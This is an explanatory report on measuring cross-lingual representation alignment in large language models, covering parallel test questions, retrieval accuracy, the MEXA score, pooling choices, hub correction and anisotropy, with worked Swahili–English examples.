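# Cross-lingual representation alignment in large language models: matching translated questions and comparing the reasoning that follows

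## What is compared when a question is asked in two languages

Cross-lingual representation alignment is the degree to which a language model's internal vectors for a text match its vectors for a translation of that text. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time, and most current ones handle many languages with a single set of weights. Researchers measure alignment to find out whether such a model represents a meaning in one form shared across languages or represents each language more or less separately. The word "alignment" has a different meaning in AI safety, where it refers to agreement between an AI system's goals and human wishes.

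A primary-school sum is enough to show what there is to compare:

> Asha has 5 mangoes. She buys 2 bags, and each bag holds 3 mangoes. How many mangoes does she have now?
>
> Asha ana maembe 5. Ananunua mifuko 2, na kila mfuko una maembe 3. Sasa ana maembe mangapi?

The Swahili lines translate the English ones, and the answer to both is 11. Versions of the same question in two or more languages are called *parallel questions*.

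### From tokens to an answer

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters, before a language model processes it. Languages that are rare in the training data tend to need more tokens. In *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM, a Google model, the same worked examples in several languages. The examples averaged 95 tokens in English, 130 in Swahili and 199 in Telugu. The two versions of the mango question therefore don't match token by token, and any comparison needs a method that doesn't depend on such a match.

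The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each *layer* updates the vector at every position using information from earlier positions, without changing the vector's length. The vector at one token after one layer is a *hidden state*, so a model with 36 layers produces 1,080 hidden states for a 30-token question before it outputs its first word. In the models discussed here, information flows only forwards through the text, so the state at the "5" in Asha's question contains no information about the bags, which are mentioned later, and only states near the end can reflect the whole question.

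At the last layer, the model turns the final position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers train a *reasoning model* to write a long chain of thought, called a *reasoning trace*, before it answers. For the mango question, the trace might be "Two bags of three make six, and five more make eleven." The trace usually appears between two special markers, and the final answer comes after the closing one.

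The *input language* is the language of the question, and the *reasoning language* is the language of the trace. The two can differ, and a model that receives the Swahili version of a question may well reason in English. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, prevented this by inserting a short phrase in the input language right after the marker that opens the trace, which reliably steered the rest of the trace into that language. Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, wanted explanations that Swahili-speaking pupils could follow, and they switched off the built-in thinking mode of the Qwen3 models they used. Thinking mode raised accuracy slightly, but it made outputs three to six times longer. In several models it also lowered a language detector's confidence that the output was in Swahili,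 and Lundin and colleagues suspect this was because the models were reasoning in English.

Swahili is a *low-resource language*, one with little text in the training data. In PaLM's data, English made up 78 percent of the tokens and Swahili 0.005 percent. The boundaries between resource levels are partly a matter of convention. Liu, Zhao and colleagues put Japanese in their middle group, while Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, count Korean and Arabic as high-resource. Both papers class Swahili as low-resource.

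To compare a hidden state from the English run with one from the Swahili run, researchers mostly use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling one of the vectors doesn't change the result, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

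### Four things that can agree

**The representation of the question** consists of the model's hidden states before any reasoning. Because a question and its translation differ in token count, a researcher has to choose one vector per question and layer. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, average the hidden states of all tokens. They score the match by retrieval accuracy, the share of texts whose nearest neighbour in the other language is their own translation, and find it highest in the middle layers. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) describes a neater way to isolate the question. The prompt in both languages ends with the same marker, which opens the reasoning trace, and the hidden state is taken there. The marker is identical and no trace exists yet,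 so any difference between the two hidden states comes mainly from the question.

Each token of the reasoning trace adds **new hidden states**, which depend on the question and on everything the model has written so far. Liu, Zhao and colleagues cut each trace off after one tenth of its sentences, two tenths and so on. At each cut, they take the hidden state at the last remaining token and compute its cosine similarity with the state at the same fraction of the English trace.

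Agreement between two **written reasoning traces** can mean that they use the same language, contain the same steps, or put the steps in the same order. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, score the content of the steps and their order separately. They do not claim that the text reveals the computation behind it. They say they compare text because reading hidden states requires a model's weights, and two of their six models are closed.

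*Answer consistency* is the share of parallel questions that receive the same **final answer**, whether right or wrong. The scoring rule matters more than one would expect, given that a number such as 11 is the same in both languages. Lundin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on Swahili word problems with a strict scorer that rejected answers with extra characters around them, such as dollar signs. Partly for that reason, GPT-4o scored 68.0 percent, compared with 78.8 percent in an earlier evaluation that had picked the best prompt for each model.

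### How they come apart

Suppose both runs on the mango question end in 11. The English trace multiplies two by three and adds five, while the Swahili trace starts with five and adds three for each bag, reaching eight and then eleven. Both traces are valid, though their steps differ. Sun and colleagues found that similar differences were common in pairs of correct answers across seven languages, not including Swahili. The responses were similar overall, but their steps and the order of those steps matched much less well. They interpret a low score as divergence rather than failure, which seems right in the mango example. That interpretation is less reassuring when the user needs the reasoning as well as the answer. A model can reach 11 by reasoning in English, but Lundin and colleagues count that as a failure for a pupil who reads only Swahili.

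A worse case is a Swahili trace that runs "five and two make seven, so the answer is eleven". The answer agrees with the English one, but the trace does not support it. *Beg to Differ* (2025) reports a test in five languages of whether traces logically support their conclusions. Comparing only the answers would have missed most of the change between high-resource and low-resource languages, because accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent while the measure of support fell by more than half.

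Answers can also match when the model has represented the two questions differently. *Maembe*, mangoes, is one letter away from *majembe*, hoes. A model that confused the two would hold a somewhat different representation of the Swahili question and still answer 11, because the sum is the same whatever Asha is buying. In most questions, a mistake like this is more likely to change the answer. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) includes a Swahili physics problem about flashes of light on a screen, with the trace that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, produced for it. In the trace, which is in English, the model is unsure how to translate *miale*, the word for the flashes, and tries "force" and then "current".

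Kang and Kim give a case in which the misreading changes the arithmetic, again with a Swahili question and an English trace from gpt-oss-20b. Two sisters are driving home with 7 adopted kittens. At home, one cat, Patchy, has had three times as many kittens as they adopted, and another, Trixie, has had 12. The correct total is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. In the trace, the model struggles with the phrase for heading home and considers whether a sister "runs a home for stray cats". The final response expresses none of this doubt, triples Trixie's 12 instead of the adopted 7, and arrives at 55.

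Kang and Kim used an automatic evaluator to classify models' wrong answers on a set of easier mathematics problems in ten languages. It attributed 82.7 percent of the errors of Qwen3-4B, a small model, to a failure to understand the question, but only 41.5 percent of those of the much larger gpt-oss-120b. This evidence is indirect because the evaluator judged text rather than hidden states, but it suggests that a larger share of a stronger model's errors have causes other than misunderstanding the question.

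In the mango problem, the model could also understand the Swahili question correctly but reason wrongly, adding 5, 2 and 3 to get 10. Comparing its hidden states during reasoning with the English ones may not reveal such an error. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that in high-resource languages such as German, the states were nearly as close to the English ones on problems the model failed in all ten attempts as on problems it solved. In Swahili, the states were further from the English ones whether the answer was right or wrong.

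The trace and the hidden states can also diverge. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues removed the trace and asked for the answer immediately, a 32-billion-parameter model still solved about a fifth of grade-school problems on the first attempt in several high-resource languages. Some of those answers came from memory, because the models still gave the old answer roughly three times in ten after the researchers changed one number in such questions. But when a model has the answer before it writes anything, two traces may differ even if it reached the answer the same way.

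### What a match between questions might license

The rest of this report is about what we can conclude about a model's reasoning and answers from a high match between parallel questions.

There is a good argument that if a model's hidden states are similar for a question and its translation, the reasoning that follows should be similar too. The later computation depends only on the hidden states and the tokens already written. If the states for the English and the Swahili question were identical at every layer and every position, the model would assign identical probabilities to the next token, and the two runs could differ only through random sampling. Nearly identical states should then usually lead to similar behaviour.

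No study measures anything so complete. A typical study reduces each question to a single vector per layer, and a question passes a retrieval test if its vector is closer to that of its own translation than to those of the other candidates. In the kitten problem, whether the answer is 40 or 55 depends on which number is tripled to get the size of Patchy's litter. A translated question's vector could easily be closer to that of the English kitten question than to any other in the set and still have lost that relation. Even if the vector preserves the relation, the reasoning could diverge at any token of the trace. How much of the argument is preserved has to be tested, and it may vary between languages, models and kinds of question.

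### The test sets

Five collections of parallel texts supply most of the evidence.

- **MGSM** (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 English word problems, each needing two to eight steps, which professional translators put into ten more languages, Swahili among them. Answers are in Arabic numerals throughout. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, warn that translation errors and details of scoring skew its results.
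- **Multilingual AIME** offers the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, in the same eleven languages as MGSM. They are far harder.
- **MMLU-ProX** contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and also comes in a shorter Lite version.
- **FLORES-200** contains no questions, only sentences with translations in about 200 languages. Liu and Niehues use 997 of them to measure how well representations match.
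- **Belebele** is a multiple-choice reading test on passages from FLORES-200, so a researcher can measure the match and the answers on the same texts.

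## Measuring question alignment by retrieval

Researchers usually measure how well parallel questions match by retrieval accuracy, which counts how often the nearest neighbour of a question in the other language is its own translation. The calculation has seven steps:

1. Choose N texts that exist in both languages, for instance the 250 questions of MGSM in Swahili and English.
2. Run each text through the model on its own. One pass over the text is enough, because the model doesn't have to write anything.
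3. Save the hidden state of every token at every layer.
4. At one layer, pool the states of each text into a single vector, for example by averaging them or by keeping only the last.
5. Compute the cosine similarity of every Swahili vector with every English vector, which gives a table of N × N numbers.
6. Count the questions whose nearest neighbour is their own translation, and divide by N.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 at the other layers and plot the accuracy against depth.

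Let cᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of Swahili question i and English question j at the chosen layer. The true pairs are then c₁₁, c₂₂ and so on, along the diagonal of the table. Retrieval can start from either language:

Swahili → English accuracy = (1/N) × the number of questions i with cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ for every j ≠ i

English → Swahili accuracy = (1/N) × the number of questions i with cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i

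A true pair is retrieved correctly from Swahili if its cosine is the highest in its row, and from English if it is the highest in its column. If the cosines were random, each of the N candidates would be equally likely to rank first, so chance accuracy is 1/N in both directions, or 0.4 percent for MGSM.

### A worked example

Here is a table of invented cosines for four questions at one layer:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 | English 4 |
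|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | **0.82** | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.75 | **0.80** | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Swahili 3 | 0.69 | 0.72 | **0.84** | 0.78 |
| Swahili 4 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | **0.85** |

Along the rows, Swahili questions 1, 3 and 4 each have their highest cosine with their own translation. Swahili question 2 has a cosine of 0.80 with its translation but 0.81 with English question 4, so Swahili-to-English accuracy is 3/4.

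The true pair has the highest value in every column, so English-to-Swahili accuracy is 4/4. In column 4, the 0.81 that caused the error is below the true pair's 0.85. English question 4 is fairly close to all the Swahili questions, which makes it a mild case of a hub, a vector that produces wrong matches because it lies near most others.

The mean cosine of the true pairs is 0.83, only 0.09 higher than the mean of the twelve wrong pairs, 0.74. The true-pair mean alone doesn't show how small that gap is. In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in real models. For each of 116 languages, they averaged the cosine with English over true translations and, separately, over mismatched sentences. Across languages, the two averages had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 and 0.91 in Llama 1. A high cosine in some language may simply mean that the model places all sentences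 in that language close to all English ones. Retrieval avoids this problem because it compares the true pair with wrong pairs from the same table.

The gap between the two directions can be much larger than in the example. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, tested multilingual models on English, Hindi, and the mixture of the two that many Indians write in Roman letters. Given an English sentence, the early multilingual model mBERT found the mixed version 55.7 percent of the time, and it did substantially worse in the opposite direction. After further training on mixed text, retrieval from the mixed version to English became the more accurate direction, at 76.2 percent. Reporting only one direction, or only the average, would miss this reversal.

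### The MEXA score

Kargaran and colleagues require both directions to succeed for the same pair. Their score, MEXA, is short for Multilingual Evaluation via Cross-Lingual Alignment. They designed it for models that learned mainly from English text, and they use English as the pivot language to which they compare every other language. The full algorithm is:

1. Take n parallel sentences in English and in another language. Kargaran and colleagues use the first 100 sentences of the FLORES-200 test portion or, to reach many more languages, 103 Bible verses.
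2. Run each sentence through the model without any instruction around it. At each layer, compute a weighted average of its T hidden states, in which the state at position t has the weight t / (1 + 2 + … + T).
3. Compute the n × n table of cosines for each layer.
4. Give pair i a 1 if cᵢᵢ is larger than every other number in row i and in column i, and a 0 otherwise.
5. Average these ones and zeros to get the score of the layer:

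   μ = (1/n) × the number of pairs i with cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i

6. Combine the layer scores into one number by taking their mean, which is the default, or their maximum.

In the worked example, pair 2 fails because of the 0.81 in its row, and the other three pairs pass, so μ is 3/4. The two-way score is at most the lower of the two one-way accuracies and at least their sum minus 1. If both one-way accuracies are 75 percent, μ can be anywhere from 50 to 75 percent, depending on how many questions fail in both directions.

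The cosine of each true pair now has to exceed 2n − 2 others instead of n − 1, which lowers the chance level to 1/(2n − 1). For the four questions above, the chance level is 1/7, compared with 1/4 in one direction. For 100 sentences it is about 0.5 percent, and Kargaran and colleagues calculate that a table of random numbers would score 0.05 or more with probability of only 0.00016. Even a modest score is therefore unlikely to be luck, though it could come from shallow cues such as shared names and digits.

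cisnlp's *MEXA*, the published code, reduces all this to two commands. It expects one text file per language, with translations on matching line numbers. A user can raise the number of sentences above the default of 100, switch from the weighted average to the last token, or replace English with another pivot.

### Earlier uses with multilingual encoders

The method predates today's language models and was first used to build the large collections of sentence pairs that translation systems learn from. *Effective Parallel Corpus Mining using Bilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018) reports that its best model ranked the correct translation first among 10 million candidates for 78 percent of sentences in one language pair. *Scalable Cross-Lingual Transfer of Neural Sentence Embeddings* (2019) then used nearest-neighbour accuracy to compare several kinds of sentence encoder as the amount of parallel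 training text grew.

The procedure had most of its present form by 2021. In *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining*, Chi, Huang and colleagues (2021) averaged the hidden vectors of each sentence and searched for the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. They did this at each layer for 36 language pairs and averaged the accuracy over both directions, as did *EASE* (2022). Both took their sentences from Tatoeba, a community collection of translations. Liu and Niehues measure alignment on FLORES-200 instead, because Tatoeba is noisy and has uneven amounts of data per language.

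Chi and colleagues studied encoders, in which each token's state depends on the words on both sides of it, so a plain average of the states is a natural summary of the sentence. The best summary is less obvious for models that generate text, because each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (2025) therefore averages the states, taken from layer 7, only for encoders. For text-generating models, it puts the sentence into a prompt that ends "means in one word:" and uses the last token's state at the final layer.

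### Turning a question into one vector

In a text-generating model, each state can reflect only its own word and the words before it, so a plain average gives more weight to the opening of the question. In the mango question, half of the averaged states come before the number of mangoes in each bag appears.

Keeping only the last token solves that problem, since its state can draw on the whole question. But the model also predicts the next token from this state, so it may reflect that prediction more than the content of the question. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging captured a text's language better, and attributes this to the last state's sensitivity to its position and to closing punctuation. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared ways of pooling token states for descriptions of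 colours. Averaging and taking the maximum gave similar results across model families, while results from the last token could be unstable and depended on the model.

The position-weighted average in MEXA is a compromise between a plain average and using only the last token. In a 30-token question, the last token has 6.5 percent of the weight and the first has 0.2 percent. The second half of the question has 74 percent of the weight, compared with 50 percent in a plain average.

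*LinguaMap* (2026) argues that averaging over tokens captures the similarity of whole prompts even when two languages are tokenized very differently, whereas matching individual tokens introduces noise. It acknowledges that averaging hides differences at individual tokens. This is a serious drawback for reasoning problems. If the model holds a crucial relation, such as which number to triple in the kitten question, mainly in the states of a few tokens, an average over the whole question will dilute it.

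Kargaran and colleagues tested their pooling options by checking how closely the resulting scores followed benchmark accuracy across languages. Averaged over nine models and three benchmarks, the correlations were:

| Pooling of tokens | Pooling of layers | FLORES-200 | Bible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Mean | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Weighted average | Maximum | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Last token | Mean | 0.93 | 0.77 |
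| Last token | Maximum | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The weighted average outperformed the last token only on the Bible verses. On FLORES-200 the choice made no difference. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that memorisation is the reason. In Dolma, a large public collection of training text, documents containing one of the exact Bible sentences were on average 92 times as common as documents containing one from FLORES-200. When a model has memorised a verse, its state at the last token may mostly encode the next word of the Bible. The same could happen with well-known benchmark questions, so the last token is a risky choice for them, at least when nothing follows the question.

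A larger comparison also supports position weighting, but less firmly. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, computed 27 alignment scores for three model families in 44 languages and correlated them with performance on three tasks. The position-weighted average was the best pooling method in more settings than any other, though not consistently. For example, in the base version of Qwen3-14B, the correlation between plain retrieval accuracy and topic classification performance was 0.79 with the weighted average, 0.65 with the unweighted average and 0.62 with the last token. In the base version of Gemma 3 12B, the order was reversed, with correlations of 0.59, 0.62 and 0.66. This is a reason to try at least two pooling methods on a new model.

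Al Ali and colleagues also tried to make the model represent a sentence's meaning in a single vector. An English prompt such as the one-word instruction does this, but the vector for a Swahili sentence then also depends on how well the model follows English instructions. They therefore devised a prompt without instructions. It contains five descriptions in the language under test, each followed by the thing described, such as "third planet from the Sun in the Solar System" followed by "Earth". The sentence to be represented comes last, and the researchers use the state from which the model would predict the next name as its vector. This method was the best in some settings and well behind in others.

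For reasoning models, a simpler solution is to use the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning trace. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* does this for 500 cybersecurity questions in English and Korean. If the tokenizer splits the marker into several tokens, the state comes from the last one. The paper scores the match with corrected cosines and correlations instead of retrieval, but a retrieval test could use the same states.

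### The candidates

Retrieval accuracy depends on the number of wrong candidates, so scores from pools of different sizes can't be compared directly. Mazumder and colleagues give each query one true translation and ten wrong candidates, so chance accuracy is 9 percent. Liu and Niehues search all 997 sentences of a FLORES-200 set, which lowers chance accuracy to 0.1 percent.

In *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017) worked out how accuracy changes with the number of candidates. Their example was face recognition, but the mathematics also applies to retrieval. For a given question, let u be the probability that its translation scores higher than a wrong candidate drawn at random. Then the translation scores higher than all k − 1 independent wrong candidates with probability uᵏ⁻¹, and the expected accuracy for a pool of k candidates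 is the average of uᵏ⁻¹ over all questions.

Small differences in u have large effects on accuracy when there are many candidates. Suppose a model always retrieves the correct translation for half of the questions, and the other half have a u of 0.99. The same model's expected accuracy is then 95 percent with 11 candidates, 68 percent with 100 and 50 percent with 997.

A researcher with results from a large pool can compute what a smaller pool would have given, without running the model again. If a translation scored higher than b of the M − 1 wrong candidates in a pool of M, its probability of coming first in a random pool of k is

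C(b, k − 1) / C(M − 1, k − 1)

where C(b, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 items from b. In the worked example, Swahili question 2 is closer to its translation than to two of the three wrong English questions. With only two wrong candidates, it would succeed in 1 of 3 possible pools, and with one wrong candidate, in 2 of 3. The other questions always succeed, so the expected Swahili-to-English accuracy rises from 75 percent with four candidates to 83 percent with three and 92 percent with two.

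This conversion works only if a candidate's score doesn't depend on which other candidates are in the pool. This is true of plain cosine similarity but not of the margin score that Liu and Niehues use, which adjusts each cosine for how close the vectors' nearest neighbours are, because those neighbours change with the pool. Predicting accuracy for a larger pool than the one tested is harder, since it requires an estimate of how u varies among questions.

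The difficulty of retrieval depends on the kind of wrong candidates as well as their number. Mazumder and colleagues draw wrong candidates of similar length to the true translation, so that length alone can't identify it. *xSIM++* (2023) criticises the FLORES-200 sets because their sentences differ too much in meaning, so retrieval never has to separate near-duplicates. It adds English sentences that are hard to tell apart from the originals. Word problems resemble each other more than news and encyclopedia sentences do, but the mango question is probably still the only one in MGSM about Asha's mangoes. A vector that encodes little more than the question's topic may therefore be enough to find it.

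Testing more questions also makes the percentage more precise. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 75 percent, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 5-point difference between two languages may be due to chance. With 997 sentences, it is about 1.4 points.

### Comparing with English or between all languages

MGSM's eleven languages allow ten comparisons with English, or 110 directions if each language serves as both query and target. Kargaran and colleagues compare only with English because they hypothesize that the models they study work through English internally. Liu and Niehues test all 1,190 directions among 35 languages.

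A language's match with English is often a reasonable stand-in for its average match with all the other languages, though this depends on the pooling. Al Ali and colleagues calculated both retrieval scores for each language. For Qwen3-14B, the correlation between the two scores across languages was 0.95 with position-weighted vectors but only 0.55 with plain averages.

Alignment with English is less useful for predicting translation quality between closely related languages. Al Ali and colleagues looked for the combination of alignment scores that best predicted translation quality. For their main set of languages, each language's alignment with English provided nearly all the useful information. But for seven pairs of close relatives, such as Czech and Slovak or Hindi and Urdu, the direct alignment between the two languages received at least 84 percent of the weight.

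Average retrieval accuracy over all language pairs depends heavily on which languages are included. Liu and Niehues report an average of 39.1 percent for Llama 3 on the languages of one task, which include Welsh, Javanese and Swahili. The same model averages 51.5 percent on the nine languages of a translation task, most of which have far more training text.

### One number from many layers

Comparisons between many models or languages usually need a single accuracy number, although a plot of accuracy by layer contains more information. Kargaran and colleagues take either the mean or the maximum over layers. Liu and Niehues average the even-numbered layers and leave out the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Al Ali and colleagues use the highest-scoring layer.

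Using the mean or the maximum across layers can change which model looks better. On FLORES-200, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has a higher MEXA score than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the mean (0.51 to 0.41), but a lower one with the maximum (0.72 to 0.77). A model can get a high maximum from a single layer where its languages match well, whereas a high mean requires them to match through much of its depth.

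Kargaran and colleagues prefer the mean as a default because it followed benchmark accuracy more closely overall. They found that it underestimated low-resource languages on Belebele, an easy reading test, where many of those languages had alignment scores near zero but reasonable accuracy. On harder science questions, the maximum overestimated them. For a study of reasoning, the maximum, which is the score at the best layer, is easier to interpret. If a match exists at any layer, later layers could in principle use it, and poor matches in the layers closest to the input and output words need not matter.

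Taking the maximum introduces a small upward bias, because the best of 36 imprecise measurements probably benefited from chance. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the layer using one half of the questions and measuring accuracy on the other half. This also halves the candidate pool, which raises accuracy, so the result is comparable only with figures from a pool of the same size.

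## Checks to make before trusting a high score

Retrieval accuracy can overstate or understate how well a model matches meanings. Shared digits, dissimilar candidates and test sentences the model has already seen can raise it, while hubs can lower it. You can test for most of these problems with the table of cosines and a few extra texts.

### Hubs

A simple test for hubs is to count how often each candidate is the nearest neighbour of a question. In the worked example, English question 4 is the nearest neighbour of two Swahili questions, English questions 1 and 3 of one each, and English question 2 of none. With exactly one translation per question, all four counts should be 1. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) uses the name "anti-hub" for a vector that is not the nearest neighbour of any other. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*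 (2019) measures hubs by the skewness of these nearest-neighbour counts, which is high when a few candidates receive most of the matches.

The column of English question 4 averages 0.81, compared with 0.74 to 0.75 for the others. Subtracting each column's mean removes this advantage:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 | English 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | **0.07** | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
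| Swahili 2 | 0.00 | **0.06** | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Swahili 3 | −0.06 | −0.02 | **0.10** | −0.03 |
| Swahili 4 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | **0.04** |

After the correction, every Swahili question scores highest with its own translation, so Swahili-to-English accuracy rises from 3/4 to 4/4. English-to-Swahili accuracy stays at 4/4 because the correction subtracts the same amount from every number in a column, which leaves their order unchanged.

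If all vectors have length 1, this correction is the same as subtracting the average Swahili vector from each Swahili vector before taking dot products. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) distinguishes such centring methods from scaling methods, which adjust each candidate's score. Centring addresses one cause of hubs, which is that vectors near the middle of the data are close to everything else. Scaling has worked better for retrieval between media, such as text and images.

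Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, give a general form of scaling. For a text x and a candidate y in the other language, let

a = cos(x, y)

b = ½ × (the mean cosine of x with its k nearest neighbours in the other language + the same mean for y)

The score is then a function of a and b. Using a alone gives plain cosine similarity, a − b is the distance margin, and a / b is the ratio margin that Liu and Niehues use. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), a popular correction, is twice the distance margin. Subtracting column means is a cruder version that treats every question as a neighbour and ignores the neighbours of x.

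For Swahili question 2 and k = 2, b is 0.7875 with the true translation and 0.8175 with English question 4. The ratios are 0.80/0.7875 = 1.016 and 0.81/0.8175 = 0.991, so the true translation ranks first.

The two-way requirement in MEXA probably removes only part of the problem with plain cosines. Artetxe and Schwenk searched for translations in large collections where only 2 to 3 percent of sentences had one. A French sentence about farm products had cosines of 0.81 to 0.82 with four English sentences, none of them its translation. Another French sentence had a cosine of only 0.74 with its correct translation, but the next candidate was at 0.50. On English and German, plain cosines gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 77.0. Accepting only pairs that were each other's nearest neighbours raised it to 82.8, and the ratio margin raised it to 94.8.

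A retrieval test should gain less than this from the correction, because every question has a translation in the pool and no single threshold has to work for every question. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) compared measures on pairs of African languages in three encoder models. Plain retrieval accuracy and the average CSLS score of true translation pairs ordered the language pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

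Margins also penalise a text that has several close paraphrases in the pool, so plain cosines are safer when a researcher deliberately adds near-copies of a question. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven ways to reduce hubs and points out that few researchers have asked whether hubs are always a nuisance. It is best to report accuracy with and without a correction. A large difference means that the vectors contain enough information to identify the translation, but a direct comparison misses it.

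### Vectors in a narrow cone

In many language models, hidden states point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured anisotropy in 21 models. In the six it presents as representative, random pairs of hidden states had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, two directions accounted for 98 percent of the variance.

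A high average cosine between random pairs doesn't by itself mean that the vectors contain little information. The average was also 0.99 in OPT-6.7B, an older model trained mostly on English, although 98 percent of the vectors' variance was spread over 3,477 directions. One likely reason is that all the vectors share a large component, which raises every cosine but doesn't count towards the variance.

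Retrieval is less vulnerable than raw cosine, but the gaps that decide the ranking become so small that rounding can erase them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. Cosines of 0.991 and 0.992 would round to the same number, and the strict inequality would count the tie as a failure. Computing the cosines in 32-bit precision avoids this.

To compare similarity between models or layers, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale each cosine s by the average cosine μ of random question pairs at the same layer:

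s′ = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

If we use the wrong pairs from the worked example as the baseline, the true-pair average of 0.83 becomes about 0.34. The rescaling doesn't change any ranking within a layer, so retrieval accuracy stays the same. It can exaggerate small differences when μ is close to 1, so Park and colleagues plot the unscaled values when they compare layers.

Subtracting a baseline without rescaling is not enough to make scores comparable between models. Idris and colleagues subtracted the average cosine similarity of all pairs from that of true pairs. The gap averaged 0.035 in AfriBERTa and 0.004 in Serengeti, yet Serengeti was much better at recognising names in one language after training on another. Within each model, language pairs with larger gaps tended to transfer better, but the correlation turned negative when the three models were pooled.

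The cone can also be narrower in some languages than in others. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) examines MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Pairs of different captions in the same language had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 in Swahili, 0.42 in English and 0.29 in German, and tighter clustering was associated with weaker retrieval. A researcher should therefore measure the random-pair baseline for each language.

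### Easy candidates, digits and perfect scores

Retrieval is easier when the candidates are dissimilar. In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on two collections with pools of up to about 1,000 sentences per language. For the better-resourced languages, two-way accuracy was 83.8 percent on FLORES-200 but only 16.9 percent on Tatoeba. They attribute the difference to Tatoeba's many similar but distinct sentences. Tatoeba is also noisier, and its set of languages is not identical, so the similarity of the candidates may not explain the whole gap. Still, the FLORES-200 score is little evidence of how well the model separates similar questions.

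Retrieval can also score well on word problems by matching names and numbers. Both versions of the mango question contain "Asha", "5", "2" and "3", so a vector that records little else could find the right match. One check is to run retrieval without a model, choosing for each Swahili question the English one that shares the most digits and names. If this reaches 90 percent, a score of 92 percent from hidden states is weak evidence of shared meaning. Another check is to compare the Swahili question with two wrong English candidates, one about mangoes with different numbers and one about something else with the same numbers. Whichever has the higher cosine similarity to the Swahili question shows whether the story or the numbers matter more to the match.

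When accuracy is close to 100 percent, it stops distinguishing between models. Suppose that each translation has a probability of 0.9999 of scoring higher than a random wrong candidate in one model, and 0.99999 in another. Their expected accuracies are 97.5 and 99.8 percent with 250 candidates, but 37 and 90 percent with 10,000. A larger or harder pool makes the difference easier to see. The gap in score between each true pair and its best wrong candidate also helps to distinguish models, since it can be large or tiny even when accuracy is perfect.

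### Bad translations and familiar sentences

Translation errors usually lower retrieval accuracy, but small ones can pass unnoticed. If the Swahili version mistakenly said that each bag held 4 mangoes, retrieval would probably still succeed, but the correct answer to the Swahili question would be 13 instead of the English 11. Comparing the two answers would wrongly suggest that the model's reasoning had diverged.

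Automatic checks can catch the worst problems. Liu and Niehues ran language identification on Serbian sentences intended for training, found that many were not in Serbian, and left the language out. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* used GPT-5.5 to rate its translated test questions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and terminology. Three people with computer science backgrounds rated 20 items from each benchmark, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.79 to 0.81. Such ratings help screen a whole test set, but someone who reads both languages should still check the numbers in the questions and the relations between them.

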